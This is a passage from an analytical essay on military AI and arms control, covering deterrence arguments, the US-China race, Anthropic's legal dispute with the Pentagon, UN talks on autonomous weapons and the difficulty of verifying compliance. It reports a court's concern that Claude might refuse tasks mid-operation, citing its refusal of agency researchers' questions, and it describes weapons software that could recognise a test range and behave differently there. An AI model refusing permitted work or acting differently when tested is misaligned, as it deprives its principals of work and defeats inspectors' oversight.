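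That disbelief is a serious problem for unilateral restraint in AI, because a rival can't see that an army has declined to install a piece of software the way it could see American nuclear weapons leave a base in 1991. The concession may therefore not reduce the rival's fear at all.

But even though the Soviet Union cheated, the United States lost very little by giving up biological weapons, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use for germs. A state should therefore be most willing to hold back first when it would not want the weapon whatever its rival did. Software that launches nuclear missiles at every alarm is a clear example, because a state has no reason to want it even if its rival has it. Image recognition for drones is a much harder case.

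### The case for arming

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, told the New York Times that the United States, China and Russia are all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction" (The Indian Express reprinted the interview). The deterrence argument behind this is:

1. A government is less likely to attack if it expects to fail or to pay heavily.
2. AI weapons can make an attack more likely to fail and more expensive.
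3. A state that might face attack should therefore build them, even if it wants peace.

Ukraine's experience strongly supports this argument. Ukraine was short of soldiers, guns and money in 2022, yet its remote-controlled boats have pinned down Russia's Black Sea fleet. If it had refused to use such weapons on principle, it would probably have lost more territory.

Suppose a government values an island at 10 and thinks an invasion would have a 60% chance of success and bring losses of 4. It expects a net gain of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 4), so it attacks. The table shows how new weapons might change its decision.

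| Who has the new weapons | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 4 | 2 |
| Only the defender | 40% | 5 | −1 |
| Only the attacker | 80% | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 60% | 4 | 2 |

A defender clearly should not be the only side without AI weapons. But once both sides have them, attacking is as tempting as it was before either did. AI weapons improve deterrence only if they help defenders more than attackers, and nobody knows yet whether they do.

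The comparison with mutually assured destruction is also doubtful. Both superpowers knew roughly what a nuclear weapon would do, and the basic technology has changed little in 80 years. But companies update many of the most powerful AI models weekly and discover their abilities along the way, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report. A state can't be confident for long in a balance that changes that fast. Luckey also has a financial interest in his argument because he sells the weapons, but he may still be right about Ukraine.

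The US position goes beyond deterrence. In July, President Trump said that America must be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). The reasoning is that the leader in AI will also lead militarily, that China would use that lead against the United States and its allies, and that slowing down would give China the lead. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people in the administration, who believed the American lead was only about six months, asked, "What about China?"

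Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a more careful version of Aschenbrenner's argument in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. He also wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, so the same objections apply.

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough military power to deter attacks, but asks which capabilities they must lead in, by how much and for how long. A six-month lead in chatbots does not give a navy more ships or a factory more drones. The American argument is weakest here, because a state can need good military AI without needing to be ahead in every kind, and the goal of staying ahead gives neither side a point at which it has enough.

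Companies also benefit from describing AI development as a race. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researcher Samm Sacks calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument in 2018, when he told senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

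The last argument for arming is humanitarian. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has long argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers because they don't panic or want revenge. The United States made a similar case in a paper for UN talks in 2018. If better weapons kill fewer civilians, and armies should use the least harmful weapon that achieves their aim, then a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

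The potential for greater accuracy is a strong argument against rejecting all AI in weapons. But more accurate strikes can still kill more civilians over the course of a war if there are more of them. If 4% of 1,000 strikes hit civilians by mistake, that is 40 strikes. If software cuts the error rate to 1% but lets a military carry out 10,000 strikes, that is 100. Greater accuracy also rarely requires removing the person, since software can warn an officer without replacing one.

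### China's case against the United States

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" at a conference in Malaysia, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He said that the United States was putting the technology into everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software. He argues that no country should dominate AI, and that China is right to strengthen its own position because the United States is trying to do so. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, used milder language, calling for "a prudent and responsible attitude" and saying that China had proposed international frameworks for military AI.

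The obvious reply is that China has large drone programmes of its own. An animated film at the 2016 Zhuhai air show depicted a group of drones destroying a missile launcher. Gao himself suggested that China's hold on rare earths could limit American military AI, which is not a call for both sides to disarm.

Gao's criticism of the United States is hypocritical but has a basis in fact. Hegseth did order his forces to "accelerate like hell", and American officials do speak of dominance. The Chinese programmes show only that China has no special claim to be the peaceful party.

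China may nevertheless want limits for selfish reasons. The New York Times reported that some Chinese officials had been privately discussing arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former US official, thinks they are more open to this than to nuclear talks because they believe the United States is ahead in AI. A country that is behind gains more from a freeze, so the United States has reason to be suspicious but also has something to bargain with.

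### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also practise restraint by refusing to let a military use its product in certain ways. Anthropic's Claude was already widely used for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations when the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's restrictions originally ran to 25 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises New York Times reporting. The company eventually reduced them to bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

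Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He considers mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democracy, even where outdated laws permit it. But he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to them because today's AI is too unreliable and proper safeguards don't exist, and he offered to help make these systems more reliable. Better technology and oversight could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, unlike the Pope's.

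The dates below come mainly from Aydın's *ABD'de mahkeme, Trump yönetiminin Anthropic'i "güvenlik riski" ilan etmesini hukuka aykırı buldu* (2026), the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the New York Times report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept his terms |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses |
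| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic files two lawsuits |
| Mid-July | The Air Force tells contractors to remove the products from weapons and control systems by 1 September |
| By mid-August | The Air Force tells them to disregard this for now |
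| 27 August | A court in California strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a proper hearing and stretched a law aimed at adversaries, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported Lin's observation that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a risk. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

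The appeals court in Washington considered a different law with a broader definition of risk. By two votes to one, it accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. The appeals judges also disagreed with the other court about Hegseth's motive, concluding that he had acted because of the failed contract talks and not because of Anthropic's public criticism.

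The second designation therefore remains in force. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a rehearing is far from certain, since such requests rarely succeed.

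The best argument against Anthropic is about who should decide how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Anthropic can answer that it never asked to approve individual operations and that every seller can decide what it sells. Both points are reasonable, and they support the Pentagon buying elsewhere, but they don't obviously support designating the company a security risk.

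It is unclear how far the two sides disagree about weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans, DW reported. If he was right, Anthropic's conditions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But in November Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). This doesn't match Amodei's statement, unless Michael meant the company's terms for other customers.

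### What one company's refusal can achieve

A company's refusal has little effect on what an army can do if a competitor sells the same thing. The Pentagon says it recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. In February more than 100 Google workers had asked their company for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). If four companies could supply a system and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is about 6%. Even if each has a 90% chance of refusing, the army would find a supplier about a third of the time. The last company to hold out also has the most to gain by giving in, because it would have no competition for the contract.

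The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model because it had no equally good substitute. Its staff tested the model's ability to find flaws in American networks and to break into those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers worked inside the agency, according to a report cited in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). A former senior official said that stopping its use of the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". In June, however, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

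Hacking foreign networks was never one of the two uses that Anthropic refused, and Amodei listed cyber operations among the work that the company supported, so this doesn't show that its restrictions collapsed when the government needed the product. The NSA's experience shows that a government can use a unique product despite an official ban. It doesn't show that the seller of such a product can make a government accept its conditions, since the Pentagon still hasn't accepted Anthropic's.

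Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A start-up that sells only to the armed forces probably can't afford to refuse the way a company with millions of civilian customers can. The appeals ruling also makes it harder for the next company to refuse, because it lets the government treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk even when the supplier has no hostile intent.

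Refusal by one company is therefore best seen as a way to delay a military use of AI and force a public argument about it. To prevent the use, all the main suppliers would have to refuse, or Congress would have to set a limit for everyone. Even a limit on every American company would not apply to Chinese companies.

### Could middle powers restrain the two largest?

If neither Washington nor Beijing will hold back, perhaps other countries could make them. Aditya Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Alex Capri (2026) proposes a remedy in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, which the National University of Singapore and the South China Morning Post published jointly on 20 February.

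Capri argues that an unrestrained AI race endangers everyone and that the United States and China have put national advantage before safety. He concludes that "middle powers" must take the lead. His core group is Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries, with important roles for Australia, Canada and Japan. They would share methods for testing AI and set common rules, perhaps through a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. They would also work directly with Silicon Valley companies and keep trying to persuade both superpowers to join.

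His own figures show how hard this would be. He says the United States and China accounted for more than 70% of AI investment last year and 80% of breakthrough research. Most of the middle powers also run critical infrastructure on American technology, so they would be trying to restrain a country that could cut them off. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, rejects this approach. According to Capri, Karp thinks AI safety simply means that America and its allies win.

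Capri's proposal is weakest on weapons. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which he presents as groundwork, excludes national defence. Several of the middle powers in his proposal are rearming, partly because they doubt that the United States would defend them. A German government that fears Russia may want AI weapons as much as an American government that fears China does.

Middle powers have some leverage that Capri doesn't discuss. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals. Their governments could in principle allow sales only to countries that accept limits on military AI, but ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can restrict their sale too, and the Netherlands is very unlikely to threaten the country whose army protects it. So far, governments have used this leverage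 against China, at American urging, rather than to restrain both sides.

Smaller steps look more realistic. Middle powers could develop tests for military AI that neither superpower controls, refuse to buy weapons that fail them, and host talks. In the South China Morning Post, Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a similar approach, with a light framework in which states agree on what counts as an extreme risk and on minimum safeguards against it. Such purchasing rules could influence American arms makers, which want export sales, but would have much less effect on the weapons that the American and Chinese armed forces order for themselves.

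## Agreements on military AI and how compliance could be checked

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, but the general laws of war still apply, so an army that uses an autonomous weapon must distinguish civilians from soldiers. Middle powers have hosted talks on military AI since 2023. Governments have produced political declarations, two understandings between American and Chinese presidents, and a plan to write rules on autonomous weapons by 2028.

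### Political declarations

The US government presented the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, and Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* soon reported 47. Neither China nor Russia had endorsed it.

The endorsing states agree on ten measures. Armed forces should review whether their AI is lawful, give each system "explicit, well-defined uses", test it throughout its life and train its users to resist automation bias. Senior officials should oversee the development of the most consequential systems. Safeguards should let armed forces disengage or switch off a system that shows "unintended behavior". An early version also included a measure to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the final text doesn't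 mention nuclear weapons.

Steene and Jenks (2023) point out in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration is not legally binding and adds no obligations under international law. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop it. They interpret the clause on audits to mean that a state's own defence staff should be able to examine how developers built a system, but that the state doesn't have to show outsiders anything. Endorsing states promise only to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Two rivals could therefore both follow the declaration faithfully and learn very little about each other's weapons. It is probably most useful inside a defence ministry, where officials can cite it to commanders who want to skip a test.

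The summit in The Hague was the first of three on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Except for the latest count, the table is based on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from the Singapore research institute RSIS.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
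| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July | No | No |

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, also leaves China out of the 2023 document's supporters, but it treats the first two summits as one, so RSIS is probably right to include China. Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit in Spain signed the declaration at the time. The later list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

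The REAIM *Pathways to Action*, which the United States and China declined to endorse, is mild and entirely voluntary. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" and that armed forces should keep records that investigators can follow. It adds that states could visit one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security".

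The document leaves out a recommendation from REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk. Several of those states had already promised human control in their own words. The vote shows that they are reluctant to be bound, but not that they were lying, since a government can intend to keep a promise and still not want other countries to define it.

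### What American and Chinese leaders have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest promise when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China published a matching account the next day, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), in which humans "instead of AI" were to keep control of the decision. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that it was the first such statement by the two countries, according to The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

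The two accounts match, so the Lima statement is a fairly reliable record of what the leaders said. But it is not a treaty, it doesn't define "control", and it provides for no checks. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software warnings a president may rely on. The best reason to believe the promise is that neither government gave up much by making it, since neither had much reason to want a machine that launches missiles by itself.

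The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader but rests on much weaker evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, using "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general. The Straits Times quotes three versions from that one interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
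- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders a campaign, and drones then choose a thousand targets by themselves. The third version allows this because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first forbids it if choosing a target counts as a military decision.

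VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. Rediff (2026), quoting Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could refer to weapons, chatbots or both. Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), so he may just have been repeating it. Trump was rejecting global rules on AI at the time of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Until one of the governments publishes a text, the agreement is best treated as an American official's description of a conversation.

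Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. That can happen under any of Bessent's three versions.

The AI dialogue between the United States and China is better documented. Both governments announced it after the September summit in nearly identical words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". China's foreign ministry didn't adopt the American term but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

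Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, lead the dialogue. They held a first session in September and planned another by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither government's announcement mentions weapons. On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", which gives his negotiators little room to offer limits.

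### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks with the best chance of producing a treaty on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its separate protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol. Even if each party had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, there would be a 72% chance of at least one objection. Several of the parties with the largest arms industries are much more likely to object than that.

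A group of government experts met in March and again from 31 August and agreed on a text that describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is (News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*). The text also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, or to whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

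The loss of "traceable" matters most for checking compliance. A weapon is traceable if investigators can work out afterwards why it struck a particular target. Without that requirement, a state could obey a future treaty but have no evidence of its compliance to show investigators.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. The table compares the result with earlier votes, using numbers from Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

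| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same report |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

About as many states support the resolution as three years ago, but they now back a much stronger request. The five states that voted against it in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained, saying it favours a binding agreement once conditions have matured, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls deliberately ambiguous (Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). Such resolutions do not bind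 any states, even those that vote for them.

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Washington had suggested taking five years to write a non-binding text, while the Red Cross wanted a result in one year. Before the conference, Russia had started a procedural fight to stop the European Union from condemning its war in Ukraine there. It dragged out the discussion during the talks, according to a Guardian report summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

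Delegates at UN talks agreed early on 21 November to give experts two years, until 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on "killer robots" and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the mandate uses a softer verb because some had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding agreement was "still open", Anews reported. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)).

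Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than any before it, because the experts now have to draft an instrument. But Fihn's pessimism is easier to defend, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028 and nobody has explained why Russia or the United States would have changed its mind by then.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty made mines much less acceptable and led many armies to destroy their stocks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain many smaller armies without restraining the American, Russian and Chinese forces that matter most to the danger of a great-power war.

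### Why compliance is hard to check

If all three great powers signed an agreement, each would want to know whether the others were cheating, and the methods of nuclear arms control don't transfer well to AI. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which revealed little else. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable exists for AI.

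Compliance is hard to check partly because the owner can change software before and after an inspection. Suppose 50 of an army's 1,000 drones carry a forbidden program. An inspector who examines 30 drones at random has a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 50, and examining 60 raises this to 96%. Sampling of this kind would work quite well for counting missiles. But if the army can load an approved program into every drone an hour before the visit and restore the forbidden one that evening, the chance is zero however many drones the inspector examines.

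A digital fingerprint helps a little. It is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. Inspectors could compare fingerprints on each visit to confirm that a drone still carries the approved program. They wouldn't know what it carried between visits, and someone would still have to examine the program before approving it. An image-recognition model consists of millions of numbers, and researchers can't yet tell from them how it will behave in every situation.

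Testing a drone on a range may not show whether it complies with an agreement, because it could be programmed to recognise the range and behave differently there. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had done this with emissions tests, programming diesel cars to recognise a test and pollute less while it lasted.

A rule that a human must approve each strike is even harder to check, because a strike looks the same from the outside whether or not anyone approved it. An observer can sometimes prove a violation from speed alone. If one control station's drones hit 200 separate targets in ten seconds, nobody there could have judged each target. But a slower attack doesn't show whether a human approved each strike. Nor does a strike made after a drone loses its radio link, because the operator may have chosen the target before the link failed.

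Armies could keep records of who approved each attack. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that a state should store a sealed record of each attack and give an international body only the record's digital fingerprint. If a strike later looked suspicious, the state could open that one record without revealing the others, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it. This method can't show that the record was accurate when the army made it, or that the officer who approved the attack had looked at the screen.

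The third difficulty is secrecy. The more an inspection reveals about whether a weapon complies with the rules, the more it usually reveals about how to defeat it. For example, an inspector who learns that a program recognises missile launchers by their wheels also learns how to hide a launcher from it. With the SS-20, a narrow measurement solved this problem. For AI, researchers would first have to find an equally narrow question whose answer would still be useful.

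### What an inspector could observe

The difficulty depends a good deal on what an agreement limits.

| Limit | What an inspector could observe | An obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of large armed uncrewed ships and aircraft | Hulls, airframes, bases and factories, partly from space | Arming civilian craft later |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Victims, wreckage and video afterwards, but very little before | Loading new software into an anti-tank drone |
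| Human approval of each strike | Records, if they are honest, and attacks too fast for people | Removing the approval step when war starts |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing, because command centres are so secret | Keeping an automatic system hidden |
| Computing power for the largest AI models | Data centres, electricity use and chip sales | Spreading the work over many small sites |

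Large vehicles are the easiest to count. Countries could avoid arguing about software by agreeing to treat every armed uncrewed ship above a certain size as autonomous, whatever its owner claims. New START similarly counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. However, such a limit would also cover ships that people steer by remote control, and it would leave out millions of small drones.

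The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people. These bans would address the moral objections most directly, but evidence of a violation would usually appear only after someone had died. They would therefore be more like the laws of war, which states enforce badly and mostly after the fact, than like nuclear arms control.

Computing power can be partly monitored. An advanced chip uses very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A centre with 100,000 of them needs about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and a rival can see it by satellite. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that such chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the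 owner had described it truthfully. The method still needs engineering work, and inspectors would need to know where most of the chips were.

A limit on computing power would suit an agreement about superintelligence, which probably requires enormous data centres. It would do little to restrict drones, whose image-recognition software needs far fewer chips.

### Three precedents

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can limit an expensive arms race without inspectors. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so large-scale cheating was difficult. The navies instead competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan grew dissatisfied with its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would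 leave the treaty, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936.

An agreement on large uncrewed ships might work in much the same way, and countries might again rush to build whatever it left out. But the comparison fails because a drone's power is harder to judge. Naval staffs could judge a battleship fairly well from its tonnage and guns, while two physically identical drones may differ enormously in power if they run different software. That software can also be updated in a week, whereas a battleship stayed roughly the same for years.

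Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons prefer to cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The CCW's parties adopted it by consensus before these lasers were in wide use, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers regularly since. Part of the reason is that it bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs.

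Armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, and some may already be in use in Ukraine. Violations of a ban on them would also be harder to recognise. A field hospital full of soldiers with burned retinas would be strong evidence of a blinding laser, but investigators couldn't tell from shrapnel wounds whether a person or a program chose the target. The precedent therefore mainly supports narrow bans on weapons that few armies want.

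An agreement on military AI without a way to check compliance could be violated in secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention was. The convention came into force in 1975 without any inspections, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. The West learned the real scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

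That is a delay of 14 years. The earlier calculation about repeated choices assumed that discovery took five years, in which case a state tempted to cheat would hold back only if it valued next year's payoff at 80% or more of this year's. With a 14-year delay, that threshold rises to 92%, and few governments are that patient.

States later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching determined cheats. American officials would probably object to inspections of AI companies for the same reasons.

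The comparison with the Soviet biological weapons program is too gloomy in two respects. The Soviet Union kept those weapons in reserve, whereas armies use drones every day, and captured drones can reveal a good deal about their software. Private companies also do much of the work on military AI, at least in the United States, and their employees change jobs, talk to reporters and sometimes protest, whereas Pasechnik had to flee his country to tell anyone. An agreement that protected people who report violations might shorten the delay in discovering them more cheaply than inspectors could, though it would help much less with China and Russia, where speaking out is dangerous.

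### Incident channels and rules for encounters

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

In September, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for informing each other of serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes how it might work. Each government would first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side informs the other, and each would need technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thinks the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental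 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The alert threshold is hard to set. If it is low, staff will receive so many messages that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is high, the first message may arrive in the middle of a crisis. A government also has to admit a failure in order to report one. The channel also depends on the other side answering, and China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

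Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft are probably the most useful measure that the two armed forces could adopt soon. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which forbade their warships to simulate attacks on each other. Their naval officers met every year to review complaints. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but those rules depend on a crew to hear a warning and turn the ship.

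Armed forces already treat uncrewed vehicles less carefully than crewed ones. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Neither incident killed anyone, which made both easier to settle. But the lack of a crew may also have made them more likely, because a captain who would never ram a ship with 300 people on board may be willing to ram an empty one.

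Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft in 2021. In the earlier example of two automated forces in a strait, a few rules would have interrupted the chain of events. They could require uncrewed aircraft to stay more than 20 kilometres from the other side's coast, so that they didn't trigger its radar. They could forbid air defences from aiming targeting radar at anything that was flying away. They could also require a craft that lost contact with its operator to return home and send a standard signal to indicate this.

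These rules avoid most of the difficulties of verification. The other side can measure distance, course and radar signals with its own instruments, so it discovers a violation within minutes without inspecting any software. The rules would make it easier to tell a government that wanted a fight from one whose drone had malfunctioned, though they would not stop a government that wanted a fight.

American and Chinese officers also have a place to discuss them. According to the White House's account of the Lima meeting, talks had resumed under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deals with safety at sea. The people at those talks know the ships and the waters, while trade negotiators handle the AI dialogue.
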